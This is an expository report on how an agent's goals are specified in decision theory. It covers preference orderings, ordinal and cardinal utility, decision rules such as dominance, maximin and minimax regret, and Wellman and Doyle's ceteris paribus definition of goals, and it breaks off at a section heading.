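# Specifying an agent's goals: preference orderings, decision rules and vague objectives

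## Goals, outcomes and preferences

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and preferences affect what it should choose. Philosophers, economists and statisticians work on it, and its examples range from catching a bus to setting government policy. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of goals. The textbook *Making Good Choices* counts clubs, corporations and governments as agents alongside individual people, provided that each decides as a single unit.

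Banfield (1959), in *Ends and Means in Planning*, describes a rational decision-maker as one who lists the actions open to him, works out the consequences of each, and takes the action whose consequences he prefers. Banfield adds that no actual choice fully meets this standard. The last step requires the decision-maker to know which consequences he prefers, and a list of goals may not be enough to determine this.

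### A firm with parts to deliver

Roland McKean, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a homely business problem to explain this. In the lecture McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, described a firm that makes industrial machinery and has to get parts to its customers. It can send them by rail, run its own fleet of trucks or pay for air freight. McKean noted that the firm would care about the speed of delivery, its reliability and the condition of the parts on arrival, as well as the cost. He put no figures on the three methods, so suppose these:

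| Option | Time to arrive | Deliveries on time | Parts damaged | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 5 days | 85% | 3% | $40 |
| Own trucks | 2 days | 95% | 2% | $70 |
| Air freight | 1 day | 90% | 1% | $160 |

The three methods are the firm's *options*, the courses of action open to it. An *outcome* is what would result from an option, described in every respect the agent cares about. Each row of the table describes one outcome. The amount of detail required therefore depends on the agent. For example, McKean pointed out that a firm with its own trucks could advertise on their sides. If the managers care about that, the advertising is part of the outcome and the table needs another column.

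Distinguishing options from outcomes matters because how much people value a thing usually depends on what they can do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks. Her preference depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Likewise, the managers may want trucks only because they want parts to arrive.

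A *goal* is something the agent wants of an outcome. It can be a condition to meet, such as "every part arrives undamaged", or a quantity to raise or lower, such as the cost per delivery. The agent's *goal system* is all of its goals together with whatever ranks them or trades them off. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, uses "goal system" more narrowly, for the set of goals alone. In the delivery problem, the firm's goals don't determine a choice until they are ranked or traded off. A manager who looks only at speed will choose air freight, one who looks only at cost will choose rail, and one who looks only at reliability will choose trucks, though all three are serving the firm's goals.

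McKean drew the same lesson. He said that ends are more than "a simple listing" of desirable things and are best pictured as a surface. If one horizontal axis is speed and the other is cost, the height of the surface above each point shows how good that combination of speed and cost is for the firm. From a list of goals, we can tell only that the surface rises towards faster and cheaper deliveries, not whether it is higher at the point for trucks or the point for air freight.

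### Ranking the outcomes

To prefer one outcome to another is to judge it better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy characterises preferences as belonging to a particular agent and always comparing two things, so "Fast delivery is good" is an evaluation but not yet a preference. A rival usage, which goes back to a 1938 proposal by the economist Paul Samuelson, equates an agent's preferences with its choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard preference as a judgment that explains the choice. On this view, an agent can choose something without having judged it better, and much of the dispute about unclear goals depends on that possibility.

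A *partial* preference concerns only one respect, as when the managers prefer rail to trucks on cost. Their *total* preference is the one they hold all things considered. How partial preferences should determine a total preference is itself a hard problem.

An agent's *preference ordering* is the relation "at least as good as" between outcomes, as the agent judges them. Writing A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B", one can define the other comparisons from it:

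- The agent *strictly prefers* A to B if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. The managers might judge that a saving of $30 does not make up for three more days' wait and more late and damaged parts. They then strictly prefer the truck outcome to the rail outcome.
- The agent is *indifferent* between A and B if A ≽ B and B ≽ A both hold. Suppose the air carrier cut its price to $90 and the managers judged the new outcome exactly as good as the one with trucks. They would be indifferent between two outcomes that differ in every column.

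If neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, the agent has not ranked the pair. This differs from indifference, in which the agent has compared the two and found them equal.

A preference ordering is *complete* if it ranks every pair of outcomes. Suppose the managers prefer trucks to rail and to air freight at its original price, but haven't decided between rail and air. Their ordering is incomplete, but this does no harm as long as they can buy the trucks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example with five objects, in which someone who knows she likes the first best doesn't need to rank the other four. The gap matters if the bank refuses the loan for the trucks, because only rail and air freight are then left, and the managers' preferences don't determine which to choose. This report later discusses whether a rational agent can have gaps that affect its choices.

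The second property is *transitivity*. An ordering is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is also at least as good as C. If managers rank trucks above air and air above rail, transitivity requires them to rank trucks above rail. Managers can easily violate this by comparing outcomes two at a time and deciding each comparison by the difference that strikes them most. They might prefer rail to trucks because of cost, trucks to air because of reliability, and air to rail because of speed. Each outcome is then worse than one of the others, so the managers have no best option to choose.

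The best-known argument against such preferences is the *money pump*. Suppose the firm starts with a rail contract. The managers prefer air freight to rail, so they pay a broker $1,000 to swap the contract. They prefer trucks to air, so they pay another $1,000 to swap again, and because they prefer rail to trucks, they pay a third time. They are back to the original rail contract and have lost $3,000. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy spells out two assumptions the argument needs, either of which someone could reject. The agent must be able to combine money with the things it is trading, and each swap must still be worth some payment to it, however much it has already paid.

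Some philosophers think the cycle itself can be reasonable. Larry Temkin argues that if different features matter in different comparisons, there is no reason to expect transitivity. John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. In his view, a fully described outcome cannot become better or worse merely because of what an agent compares it with, and if the comparison changes something the agent cares about, that change belongs in the description. Broome seems to have the stronger argument in the delivery case. The managers' preferences formed a cycle because they ignored three of their four goals in every comparison, and nothing about rail freight changed between comparisons.

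### What utility numbers record

Numbers are often more convenient to work with than an ordering. A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that better outcomes get higher numbers and equally good outcomes get the same number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for any finite set of outcomes, such a function exists exactly when the preference ordering is complete and transitive. This is because, if the agent has ranked every pair and the rankings don't form a circle, we can list the outcomes from worst to best, with ties where needed, and number the positions.

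The word "utility" has misled people. Nineteenth-century economists mostly used it to mean a quantity of pleasure, and they explained preferences by saying that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that economists should make do with rankings. Modern decision theory starts from preferences and uses utility numbers only to represent them, so an agent without feelings, such as a firm, can have a utility function.

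Suppose the managers decide that air freight is better than rail but worse than trucks. The numbers 3 for trucks, 2 for air and 1 for rail represent this ordering, and so do 100, 7 and −5. These utilities are *ordinal*, meaning that only their order matters, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. No one can tell from them whether air freight is almost as good as trucks or barely better than rail.

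That becomes a serious limitation when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one option gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of two outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first option has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers are only ordinal, the best outcome could just as well be numbered 10 instead of 5. The second option then has the higher average, 5 against 3, although the agent's preferences between the four outcomes have not changed.

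*Cardinal* utilities also record the relative size of the differences. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to obtain them by asking about gambles. Give the worst outcome, rail, the number 0 and the best, trucks, the number 1. Then offer the managers a choice between air freight for certain and a gamble that yields the truck outcome with probability *p* and the rail outcome otherwise. If *p* is close to 1 they will take the gamble, and if it is close to 0 they will take the air freight. Somewhere in between they are indifferent. Say this happens at *p* = ¾. The utility of air freight is then

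u(air) = ¾ × u(trucks) + ¼ × u(rail) = ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾.

So air freight lies three quarters of the way up from rail to trucks, and the step from rail to air is three times the step from air to trucks. The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. With 1 for rail and 5 for trucks, air freight would get 4, and the first step would still be three times the second. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change what they represent. Temperature scales work the same way. The gap between 41 and 43 degrees Celsius equals the gap between 27 and 29, and the two gaps are still equal when converted to Fahrenheit.

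The method assumes that the managers value a gamble at the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived this from further conditions on preferences between gambles, but it is already a commitment about how to choose under risk. *Decision rules*, the procedures that turn options, beliefs and preferences into a choice, differ on whether to accept it. The method also does not allow comparisons of utility between people. Even if the sales manager and the transport manager both put air freight at ¾, a switch from rail to air may be worth more to one than to the other.

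### Ends, means and things that resemble goals

McKean described operations research as the use of scientific method to choose among alternative means to our ends. A *means* is something an agent wants for the sake of something else, its *end*. Within a firm, whether something is a means or an end depends on one's position. For the transport department, trucks are a means to prompt delivery, but for the directors, prompt delivery is a means to sales and profit. Edvardsson Björnberg accordingly treats means and ends as a relation between two goals, where the agent sets one in order to contribute to the other.

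One way to tell a means from an end is to ask whether the agent would still want it if a substitute were available. If the managers want trucks only for prompt delivery, they should lose interest in trucks once the railway offers the same service for less. If they would still want the trucks, owning a fleet is one of their ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) reports that the logician Georg Henrik von Wright drew a related distinction in 1963 between preferring one state of affairs to another and preferring one means or method to another.

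Even technical-sounding words such as "efficient" depend on a choice of goal. McKean illustrated this with an example from the economist Frank Knight. All the energy that goes into a steam engine comes out again in some form, so every engine would be 100 per cent efficient if engineers did not count only the *useful* output. An engine that wastes fuel may still be an efficient way for a particular business to make money. Someone who calls one delivery method more efficient than another has likewise decided what the firm is trying to achieve.

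Goals also differ from wishes, intentions and constraints. *Making Good Choices* defines a goal as something the agent wants to achieve and has to make a decision in order to achieve. The managers may *wish* for clear skies over the airports, but this is not a goal because they have no decision to make about the weather. Edvardsson Björnberg observes that *intentions* function in much the same way as goals, because both rule options out in advance. For example, a philosopher whose goal is to submit a paper on Thursday will not keep wondering whether to spend the week climbing in remote mountains. But an intention usually specifies an action, such as sending Monday's order by truck, while the goal of prompt delivery leaves the method open.

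A *constraint* is a limit within which the agent must choose. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, counts everything the reasoner takes as given as a constraint, including the set of alternatives. A standard example, from Simon (1976), *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, is finding the cheapest adequate diet. Low cost is the goal, and the required amounts of nutrients are constraints. A diet that falls short of these amounts is unacceptable at any price, and exceeding them does not make a diet better.

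The same concern can be either a constraint or the objective. McKean's firm might look for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours, which makes speed a constraint. Rail is too slow, and trucks and air freight are both fast enough, so the firm chooses trucks because they cost less. The extra day that air freight would save doesn't affect the choice. Or the firm might fix a budget of $200 per delivery and look for the fastest service it can buy, in which case it chooses air freight. An instruction to deliver "quickly and cheaply" is compatible with both procedures, even though they lead to different choices.

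*Making Good Choices* takes the agent's goals as the starting point of practical reasoning and does not evaluate them. But it also tells the agent to identify exactly what the goal is and analyse its parts before comparing options. So a goal can be exempt from evaluation and still be unclear. To choose rationally, does an agent need a complete ordering of outcomes, with a measure for each goal and a rate at which to trade one goal for another, or can it manage with less?

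Philosophers disagree about how precise an agent's goals and preferences should be. *When Is a Goal Rational?* (Edvardsson and Hansson, 2005) lists properties that help an agent achieve a goal, including precision and the agent's ability to tell how much progress it has made. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires a complete preference ordering. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that rationality governs the judgments an agent actually makes but does not require it to compare every pair of options. Most decision theorists take an intermediate position, allowing gaps in an agent's preferences as long as the agent could fill them without contradicting itself.

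## What a decision rule has to know about the goal

The simplest argument for precise goals starts from what a decision rule does, which is to turn options, beliefs and preferences into a choice. The argument has three premises:

1. A decision rule takes the agent's preferences between outcomes as an input.
2. Those preferences depend on the agent's goals, so if a goal is undefined, the preferences that depend on it are undefined too.
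3. A rule with an undefined input gives no output.

The agent must therefore specify the goal before the rule can select an option. German textbooks for business students teach decision-making in this order. In Laux's *Entscheidungstheorie*, the decision-maker makes the goal system precise straight after formulating the problem, before searching for alternatives and choosing between them. Fleßa, in a University of Greifswald lecture course of the same name, adds that the decision-maker must give each goal a weight.

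McKean's steam engine example supports the argument. If efficiency counted all the energy an engine puts out, and not just the useful energy, every engine would be 100 per cent efficient, and an instruction to buy the most efficient one would fit them all. Suppose one engine turns 18 per cent of the fuel's energy into motion and 30 per cent into heat that could warm the building, while another turns 12 per cent into motion and 60 per cent into such heat. If only motion is useful, the first engine is more efficient, by 18 per cent to 12. If warming the building is useful as well, the second is more efficient, by 72 per cent to 48. The buyer has to decide what the engine is for, and more accurate measurements won't help with that.

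But the engine example also shows that premise 3 is too simple. The instruction without "useful" still had an output, which was every engine. And decision rules differ in how much of an agent's preferences they use, so a goal can be undefined in a way that doesn't affect a particular rule's output.

### How much each rule requires

The least demanding rule is *dominance*. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The rule is to discard any dominated option. Suppose a second airline offers McKean's firm one-day delivery at $180, with 88 per cent of deliveries on time and 1 per cent of parts damaged. The first airline is just as fast, damages no more parts, costs less and is more often on time, so the managers can reject the second without deciding what a day's delay is worth. They need only an ordering within each goal and the assumption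 that an improvement on one goal is welcome whatever the results on the others.

Even these orderings depend on knowing what the client wants. *Mehrzielplanung*, a set of slides on planning with several goals from BOKU, a university in Vienna, warns that planners often cannot find the non-dominated solutions unless the client states a preference. A high water level in a reservoir, for instance, is good for irrigation and bad for flood protection. An engineer who doesn't know which of these the client wants cannot tell whether to rank a higher level as better or worse.

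Dominance seldom narrows the choice to a single option. It doesn't rule out rail, trucks or the first airline, since each is best on at least one goal. To choose among them, the managers need a rule that compares whole outcomes, and if they are unsure what will happen, the rule must also account for that.

*Treffen von Entscheidungen bei unvollkommener Information*, teaching material from HSWT, a Bavarian university of applied sciences, gives a worked example with five investments. The income from each, in thousands of euros, depends on which of four states of the world occurs. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the incomes.

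| Investment | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Worst income | Largest regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in Switzerland | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| Cayman Islands foundation | 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| Wind farm | 85 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 26 | 23.75 |
| Company bond | 110 | 10 | −20 | 0 | −20 | 40 | 25 |
| Extending the family farm | 30 | 20 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 80 | 16.25 |

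*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In this example, that option is the Cayman Islands foundation, which brings in at least 10. To apply maximin, an investor needs a single ordering over outcomes, so that she can find the worst outcome of each option and then the best of those. The size of the gaps between outcomes doesn't matter. If the bond paid a million in state 1 instead of 110, she would still choose the foundation. HSWT objects that maximin represents each option by its worst value alone. The objection is reasonable, but ignoring the other values is also why maximin requires so little of the investor's preferences.

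*Minimax regret* gives a different answer. An option's regret in a state is how far it falls short of the best option in that state. In state 1 the bond is best, with 110, so the foundation's 20 has a regret of 90. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is the wind farm, at 26. Calculating regret requires subtracting one outcome's value from another's, so the investor needs cardinal utilities and not just an ordering. The table treats every extra thousand euros as equally valuable, and an investor may disagree. Suppose she needs a large sum to buy a neighbour's land, so that the bond's income in state 1 has a utility of 200 while every other outcome keeps its utility. The order of the outcomes is unchanged, but the wind farm's largest regret rises to 115 while the bond's stays at 40, so the rule now selects the bond.

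*Expected utility* also requires cardinal utilities, along with probabilities. The agent chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. If the four states are equally likely, this is the plain average in the last column of the table. With the original numbers, the Swiss investment and the bond tie at 25. With 200 in place of 110, the bond wins with 47.5.

A smaller example shows what an ordering leaves out. Suppose a customer's machine has broken down, and the spare part could arrive today (*a*), tomorrow (*b*) or next week (*c*). The customer prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, and has to choose between *b* for certain and a carrier that gives an even chance of *a* or *c*.

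- With utilities of 10, 6 and 0, the certain delivery is worth 6 and the gamble ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so the customer should take the certain delivery.
- With utilities of 10, 4 and 0, the certain delivery is worth 4 and the gamble is still worth 5, so the customer should gamble.

The order is the same in both cases. If *x* is the utility of *b*, the certain delivery has the higher expected utility only when *x* is above 5, but the ordering establishes only that *x* is between 0 and 10. Minimax regret has the same threshold, because taking *b* means missing out on 10 − *x* if the gamble would have succeeded, while gambling means missing out on *x* if it fails. The first figure is smaller when *x* is above 5.

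Under maximin, by contrast, the customer takes *b* whatever *x* is, because the worst outcome of the gamble is *c*. The rule settles the choice by adding an extremely cautious view about how much risk to run, which was not part of the customer's goal of prompt delivery. So when somebody says that a rule works with a loosely stated goal, it is worth checking whether the rule supplies what the goal leaves out.

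### The parts of a goal statement

German-language decision theory gives an unusually detailed account of what a goal must include for the more demanding rules to work. *Betriebswirtschaftliche Entscheidungslehre*, a textbook on business decisions by Bamberg, Coenenberg and Krapp, divides a decision problem into two halves, the decision field and the goal system. The decision field consists of the actions open to the agent, the possible states of the world and the consequences of each action in each state. The goal system has its own parts and requirements.

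A table in Universität Bremen's introductory business course, *Einführung in die Betriebswirtschaftslehre*, divides a goal into content (what the firm should achieve), extent (how much) and date (when). Its example is to raise market share by 5 per cent by December 2007. This is far more precise than "grow", but still ambiguous. A firm with 20 per cent of the market could read it as a target of 21 per cent (a 5 per cent increase) or 25 per cent (an increase of five percentage points). It could also measure its share by revenue or by units sold.

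The extent of a goal specifies whether the agent wants to maximise (or minimise) a quantity, reach a level, or hold the quantity fixed. Suppose three advertising campaigns would bring a firm's market share to 22, 26 and 30 per cent. If the firm wants the largest possible share, it should choose the third. If it wants at least 25 per cent, the second and third are equally good for this goal, and it can choose between them on cost. If it wants to stay as near as possible to 25 per cent, perhaps because a larger share would lead the competition authority to intervene, it should choose the second. Saying only that market share is the goal does not settle which of these rankings applies.

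Content, extent and date describe what the agent is aiming at. To compare outcomes that achieve it to different degrees, the agent also needs preferences, and the German literature distinguishes four kinds:

- Preferences over *amount* cover whether more of a quantity is better and how much each further unit adds.
- Preferences over *kind* cover how to weigh one goal against another, which includes the trade-off rate.
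- Preferences over *time* cover how to compare a result now with a result later.
- Preferences over *risk* cover how to compare a certain result with an uncertain one.

Lecture notes from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, which draw on Franz Eisenführ and Martin Weber's textbook *Rationales Entscheiden*, use a shorter list. They divide a decision problem into alternatives, environment and preferences. Preferences cover the quantities the agent is aiming at and its attitudes to risk and time.

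The four kinds are easier to define separately than to tell apart in an agent's choices. Suppose someone is indifferent between €40 for certain and an even chance of €100 or nothing, although the gamble pays €50 on average. She may dislike risk, or she may not mind it but get less from the second €50 than from the first. Either way, she gives the same answer, and the method of gambles assigns her the same utilities. German authors have long argued over which preferences such utilities express, and Bamberg and colleagues devote a section to the question. The answer doesn't affect choices between gambles, because expected utility requires only the combined figure. It would matter to someone using the same utilities to judge how much better off a certain €100 would make her than a certain €50.

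### Ways a goal can fall short

Few goals that people state contain all these parts. An agent only has to specify its goals in enough detail for its rule to separate the available options, and with less detail the rule may still narrow them to a shortlist. It is therefore too strong to conclude from the three-premise argument that no rule can select anything when parts are missing. How serious the problem is depends on which parts are missing.

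In the most serious case, the agent has no goal that bears on the choice. No rule can then rank the options, just as an engineer can't rank engines without a notion of useful output. More commonly, an agent has several goals and leaves one off the list, and the rule works normally. If the managers at McKean's firm look for the cheapest 48-hour service and forget about reliability, they will get a definite answer and won't be able to tell from it that anything is missing. Sometimes people leave a goal out on purpose. Laux lists "goal suppression" as a substitute for maximising utility, alongside ranking goals strictly by importance and setting minimum levels for all but one.

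A goal may also lack a measure. McKean imagined oil companies choosing how to store petroleum products. They could specify how much gum the product may contain, but they would have to decide whether to test it after two months or six. They might also care about sediment, colour or ash content, and he thought an expert could list a dozen or more such variables. Until a company chooses a measure, it has no ordering within the goal of keeping the product in good condition, so it can't even apply dominance unless all the candidate measures agree. If one storage method gives a better product than another on every test at both dates, and costs no more, the company can reject the worse method without choosing a test.

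In practice a missing measure rarely stops a decision, because somebody supplies one. McKean, whose lecture elaborated work by Charles Hitch, quoted Hitch's complaint that analysts usually adopted the first plausible measure of success that came to mind. A measurable test that people actually use to compare options is called a *criterion*. A precise criterion is enough for a decision rule to produce an answer, but the answer can be bad if the criterion is a poor stand-in for the goal. McKean illustrated this with a joke about a motorcycle policeman outside Chicago who was closing in on a speeding car and judging his own speed by the gap between them. When the car suddenly accelerated away, he concluded that his motorcycle had stopped. He got off to see what was wrong, and ended up unconscious beside the smashed motorcycle.

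An unstated period or attitude to risk usually does less damage than a missing measure. If one method of storage leaves less gum after two months and another leaves less after six, a company that hasn't chosen a period can't choose between them, but it can still discard a third that is worse at both dates. The effect of an unstated attitude to risk depends on the decision rule. Minimax regret and expected utility can't be applied until the investor in the HSWT example has cardinal utilities for the possible incomes. Dominance works without them, but it eliminates none of the five investments, since none is at least as good as another in every state. If the investor says only that she cannot afford to lose money, that is enough to rule out the bond. As McKean pointed out, "Maximise profits" specifies neither when the profits should come nor how much risk to take for them.

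An example from Fleßa shows the effect of an unstated trade-off rate. A youth centre faces cuts to its public grant and needs to save money on its laundry. It can keep its half-time laundry worker for €22,500 a year, pay an outside firm €17,500, or have the director's wife do the washing unpaid and spend only €7,500 on materials. The staff want to keep their colleague and resent a volunteer competing with paid work. Fleßa scores each option from 1 (good) to 3 (poor), so the lowest total wins.

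| Goal | Keep the worker | Outside firm | Volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Staff satisfaction | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cleanliness and reliability | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total with equal weights | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Total with staff satisfaction × 5 | 11 | 13 | 18 |

None of the three options dominates another, so the choice depends on the weights, but the centre doesn't need to know them exactly. If staff satisfaction has weight *w* and the other two goals have weight 1, the totals, where lower is better, are 6 + *w* for keeping the worker, 3 + 2*w* for the outside firm and 3 + 3*w* for the volunteer. The volunteer loses to the outside firm for any positive *w*, and keeping the worker becomes the best option once *w* exceeds 3. So the centre only has to decide whether staff satisfaction matters more than three times as much as each of the other goals. Fleßa requires a weight for every goal,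 which is more than his example needs. The scoring is more questionable, because it turns rankings into numbers and adds them as though they were cardinal, so a saving of €5,000 and a further saving of €10,000 each count as one step.

All the goals discussed so far are *underspecified*, meaning that each has a missing part the agent could fill in. A *vague* goal, by contrast, has borderline cases, where no fact settles whether an outcome achieves it. Suppose the youth centre wants the cheapest laundry service that gets its sheets clean, and one service returns them faintly grey, so that it would be neither right nor wrong to call them clean. If that service costs more than one whose sheets are plainly clean, the vagueness makes no difference, because the centre can choose the cheaper service. If the service with greyish sheets is the cheapest, the rule leaves two options, that service and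 the cheapest one whose sheets are plainly clean. Choosing the greyish sheets once may do no harm, but the centre could accept slightly greyer ones every month until they were plainly dirty.

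## Goals as preferences with other things equal

Suppose the youth centre settles its borderline cases, so that every sheet counts as either clean or not clean. The goal of clean sheets then divides all outcomes into those that meet it and those that don't. AI researchers who work on planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions, have usually given their programs yes-or-no goals of this kind. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, objected that such a goal gives a program no basis for choosing between two plans that achieve it, and no guidance when no plan does.

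*Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (Boutilier, 1994) gives an example of the second problem. An agent's goal is to get parts A and B to a certain place by 5 p.m., but it can't find B. It could deliver A alone, look for substitute parts or wait until next week. All of these miss the goal, so the goal gives no reason to prefer one over another.

Wellman and Doyle illustrate the first problem with a standard example from planning research, a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Outcomes with bananas can differ in how long the monkey took to get them, the number and quality of the bananas, whether the monkey slips on a peel, and even whether it wins the state lottery ten years later. Many of these outcomes are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas. Yet an observer who judged the monkey only by its goal would find nothing irrational in a plan that took a day's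 work and led to a bad fall and a single rotten banana.

The monkey shows that having a goal can't mean judging every outcome that meets the condition to be at least as good as every outcome that doesn't. *A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proves that this reading also fails once an agent has two goals. *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* (Doyle and Wellman, 1994) gives the example of someone who wants a job with high pay and short hours. If every high-paid job is at least as good as every low-paid one, then a high-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a low-paid job with short hours. But if every job with short hours is at least as good as every job with long hours, the reverse is also true, so the two jobs must be equally good. Someone who prefers either job to the other therefore can't have both goals. However many goals an agent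 has, this reading allows only three grades of outcome: those that achieve all of the goals, some of them or none.

### The definition

Wellman and Doyle's solution is to compare only outcomes that are alike in every other respect. The Latin phrase for this is *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". Their definition has four steps:

1. Choose a *framing*, which is a list of attributes that describes every outcome and gives no two outcomes the same description.
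2. Make the condition in question one of the attributes, with the values "met" and "not met".
3. For each combination of values of the remaining attributes, compare the outcome in which the condition is met with the outcome in which it is not. If only one of the two is possible, skip the comparison.
4. The condition is a *goal* if meeting it is at least as good in every comparison. It is a *strict goal* if meeting it is also better in at least one.

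In symbols, with *g* for the condition and *r* for the values of the remaining attributes, *g* is a goal if (*g*, *r*) ≽ (not-*g*, *r*) for every *r* compatible with both *g* and not-*g*.

Suppose the monkey's outcomes vary only in whether it has bananas, whether it spent an hour or a day looking, and whether it slipped. Bananas are a goal if the monkey is at least as well off with them as without them in each of the four combinations of time and slipping. This doesn't imply that the monkey is better off with bananas after a day's search and a slip than without them after an hour's search and no slip. Bananas can still be a goal if they sometimes make no difference, as when the monkey is too sick to eat, but not if the monkey would be better off without them in even one combination.

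The definition also applies to quantities such as cost. Low cost is a goal if a cheaper outcome is never worse than a more expensive one that is otherwise the same. The dominance rule relies on the same assumption. Multiattribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory that deals with outcomes that vary in several respects, has a similar condition called *preferential independence*. It requires that an agent's preferences over the values of one attribute not depend on the values of the others. Wellman and Doyle's condition is slightly looser because it allows an agent to care about an attribute in some circumstances and be indifferent to it in others.

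### How the description affects the goal

Preferences often depend on other attributes. Wellman and Doyle imagine a dog owner who prefers to wear a raincoat when she is in the rain and not to wear one otherwise. She also prefers to be out of the rain, and prefers her dog to have no fleas. If the attributes are raincoat, rain and fleas, then staying out of the rain and having a dog without fleas are both goals. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is a goal, because her preference between them depends on whether she is in the rain.

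But wearing a raincoat becomes a goal if someone describes the same outcomes differently. Replace the attribute "in the rain" with two others, as in this table, which leaves out the fleas:

| Outcome | Wearing a raincoat | Raincoat on and out of the rain | No raincoat and out of the rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain with a raincoat | Yes | No | No |
| In the rain without one | No | No | No |
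| Out of the rain with a raincoat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Out of the rain without one | No | No | Yes |

Every row is different, so the framing is legitimate. Only the two rows in the rain differ in the first attribute and agree in the other two. The test therefore makes just one comparison, in which the owner prefers the outcome with the raincoat, so wearing a raincoat is the goal. If the two extra attributes were instead "raincoat on and in the rain" and "no raincoat and in the rain", the test would compare only the outcomes out of the rain, and going without a raincoat would be the goal, even though the owner's preferences are the same.

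Accepting only *exact* framings, in which every combination of attribute values is a possible outcome, would exclude the framing in the table, because nobody can be both without a raincoat and wearing one out of the rain, but it wouldn't solve this problem. Wellman and Doyle state that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. For example, someone might prefer high pay to low and short hours to long, and choose high pay with long hours over low pay with short hours. When the attributes are pay and hours, short hours are a goal for this person. Each job can also be described by its hours and by whether it is "mixed", meaning that it has exactly one of the two advantages. This framing is also exact, since its four combinations correspond to the four kinds of job. Of the two mixed jobs, the one with short hours has low pay and the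 one with long hours has high pay. This person prefers the second, so short hours are no longer a goal. "Mixed" is an odd attribute to choose, but the definition doesn't exclude it. The account therefore depends on whoever describes the outcomes to pick sensible attributes.

Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to repair a goal that fails the test as the raincoat did:

- Build the qualification into the goal. "Either I am out of the rain or I am wearing a raincoat" is a goal in a suitable framing.
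- Find a deeper goal. The owner wants the raincoat in order to stay dry, so "I am dry" may be a goal where "I am wearing a raincoat" is not.
- Make the goal conditional, by considering only the outcomes in which she is in the rain. Among those, wearing a raincoat is a goal.

A deeper goal explains the most, but it can be hard to find and may cover only part of the preference. For example, the wish to be dry doesn't explain why the owner dislikes raincoats in fine weather. That dislike must come from another goal, such as comfort.

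The conditional repair needs no such explanation. Boutilier and other AI researchers later developed it into *CP-nets*, or conditional preference networks. A CP-net has a table for each attribute. The table shows which value the agent prefers, other things equal, for each setting of the attributes that the preference depends on. For the dog owner, the table for rain has one line (out of the rain is better) and the table for the raincoat has two (better on in the rain, better off otherwise). These three lines rank all four outcomes. From best to worst, they are out of the rain without a raincoat, out of the rain with one, in the rain with one, and in the rain without one. Each outcome differs from the next in a single attribute, so each step in the ranking follows from one of the lines.

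### What a set of goals leaves unranked

If the description includes fleas again, the owner's tables no longer rank every pair of outcomes. For example, they don't determine whether she would rather be soaked with a flea-free dog or dry with an infested one. Wellman and Doyle proved that, in general, one can infer from a set of goals that outcome A is at least as good as outcome B only if A meets every goal that B meets and the two are the same in everything the goals don't cover.

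This relation is transitive but far from complete. Suppose a job seeker's goals are high pay and short hours, and jobs also differ by city. The goals don't rank a high-paid job with long hours against a low-paid job with short hours, or two jobs in different cities that both have high pay and short hours. They don't even rank a job that meets both goals above one that meets neither if the cities differ, because the job seeker may care a great deal about the city.

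The share of outcome pairs that the goals leave unranked grows quickly as goals are added. With everything else held fixed, two goals give four possible outcomes and rank five of the six pairs. Ten goals give 1,024 outcomes and 523,776 pairs, but rank only 58,025 of those pairs, or about 11 per cent.

More careful reasoning from the same goals wouldn't rank the pairs of outcomes that the partial ordering leaves unranked. Wellman and Doyle showed that, in an exact framing, the partial ordering contains every comparison on which all complete orderings compatible with the goals agree. For any pair it leaves out, one compatible ordering ranks the first outcome strictly higher and another ranks the second strictly higher. McKean made the same point informally when he compared ends to a surface.

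Wellman and Doyle conclude that goals alone are an inadequate basis for rational action. They say an agent that wants a unique choice in every situation must also specify how strongly it prefers one goal to another and how its goals interact. Rules that rank goals by importance or give each a fixed number of points add such information to complete the preference ordering. But the proof concerns what one can infer from a list of goals, and doesn't show that an agent must have a complete ordering. Wellman and Doyle assumed one from the start and treated goals as a partial description of it. Doyle and colleagues dropped that assumption in *A Logic of Relative Desire*.

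They still saw a use for goals. A program can easily check whether it has met a condition and can then stop searching, whereas maximising expected utility may require far more computation.

### Parts of goals and side effects

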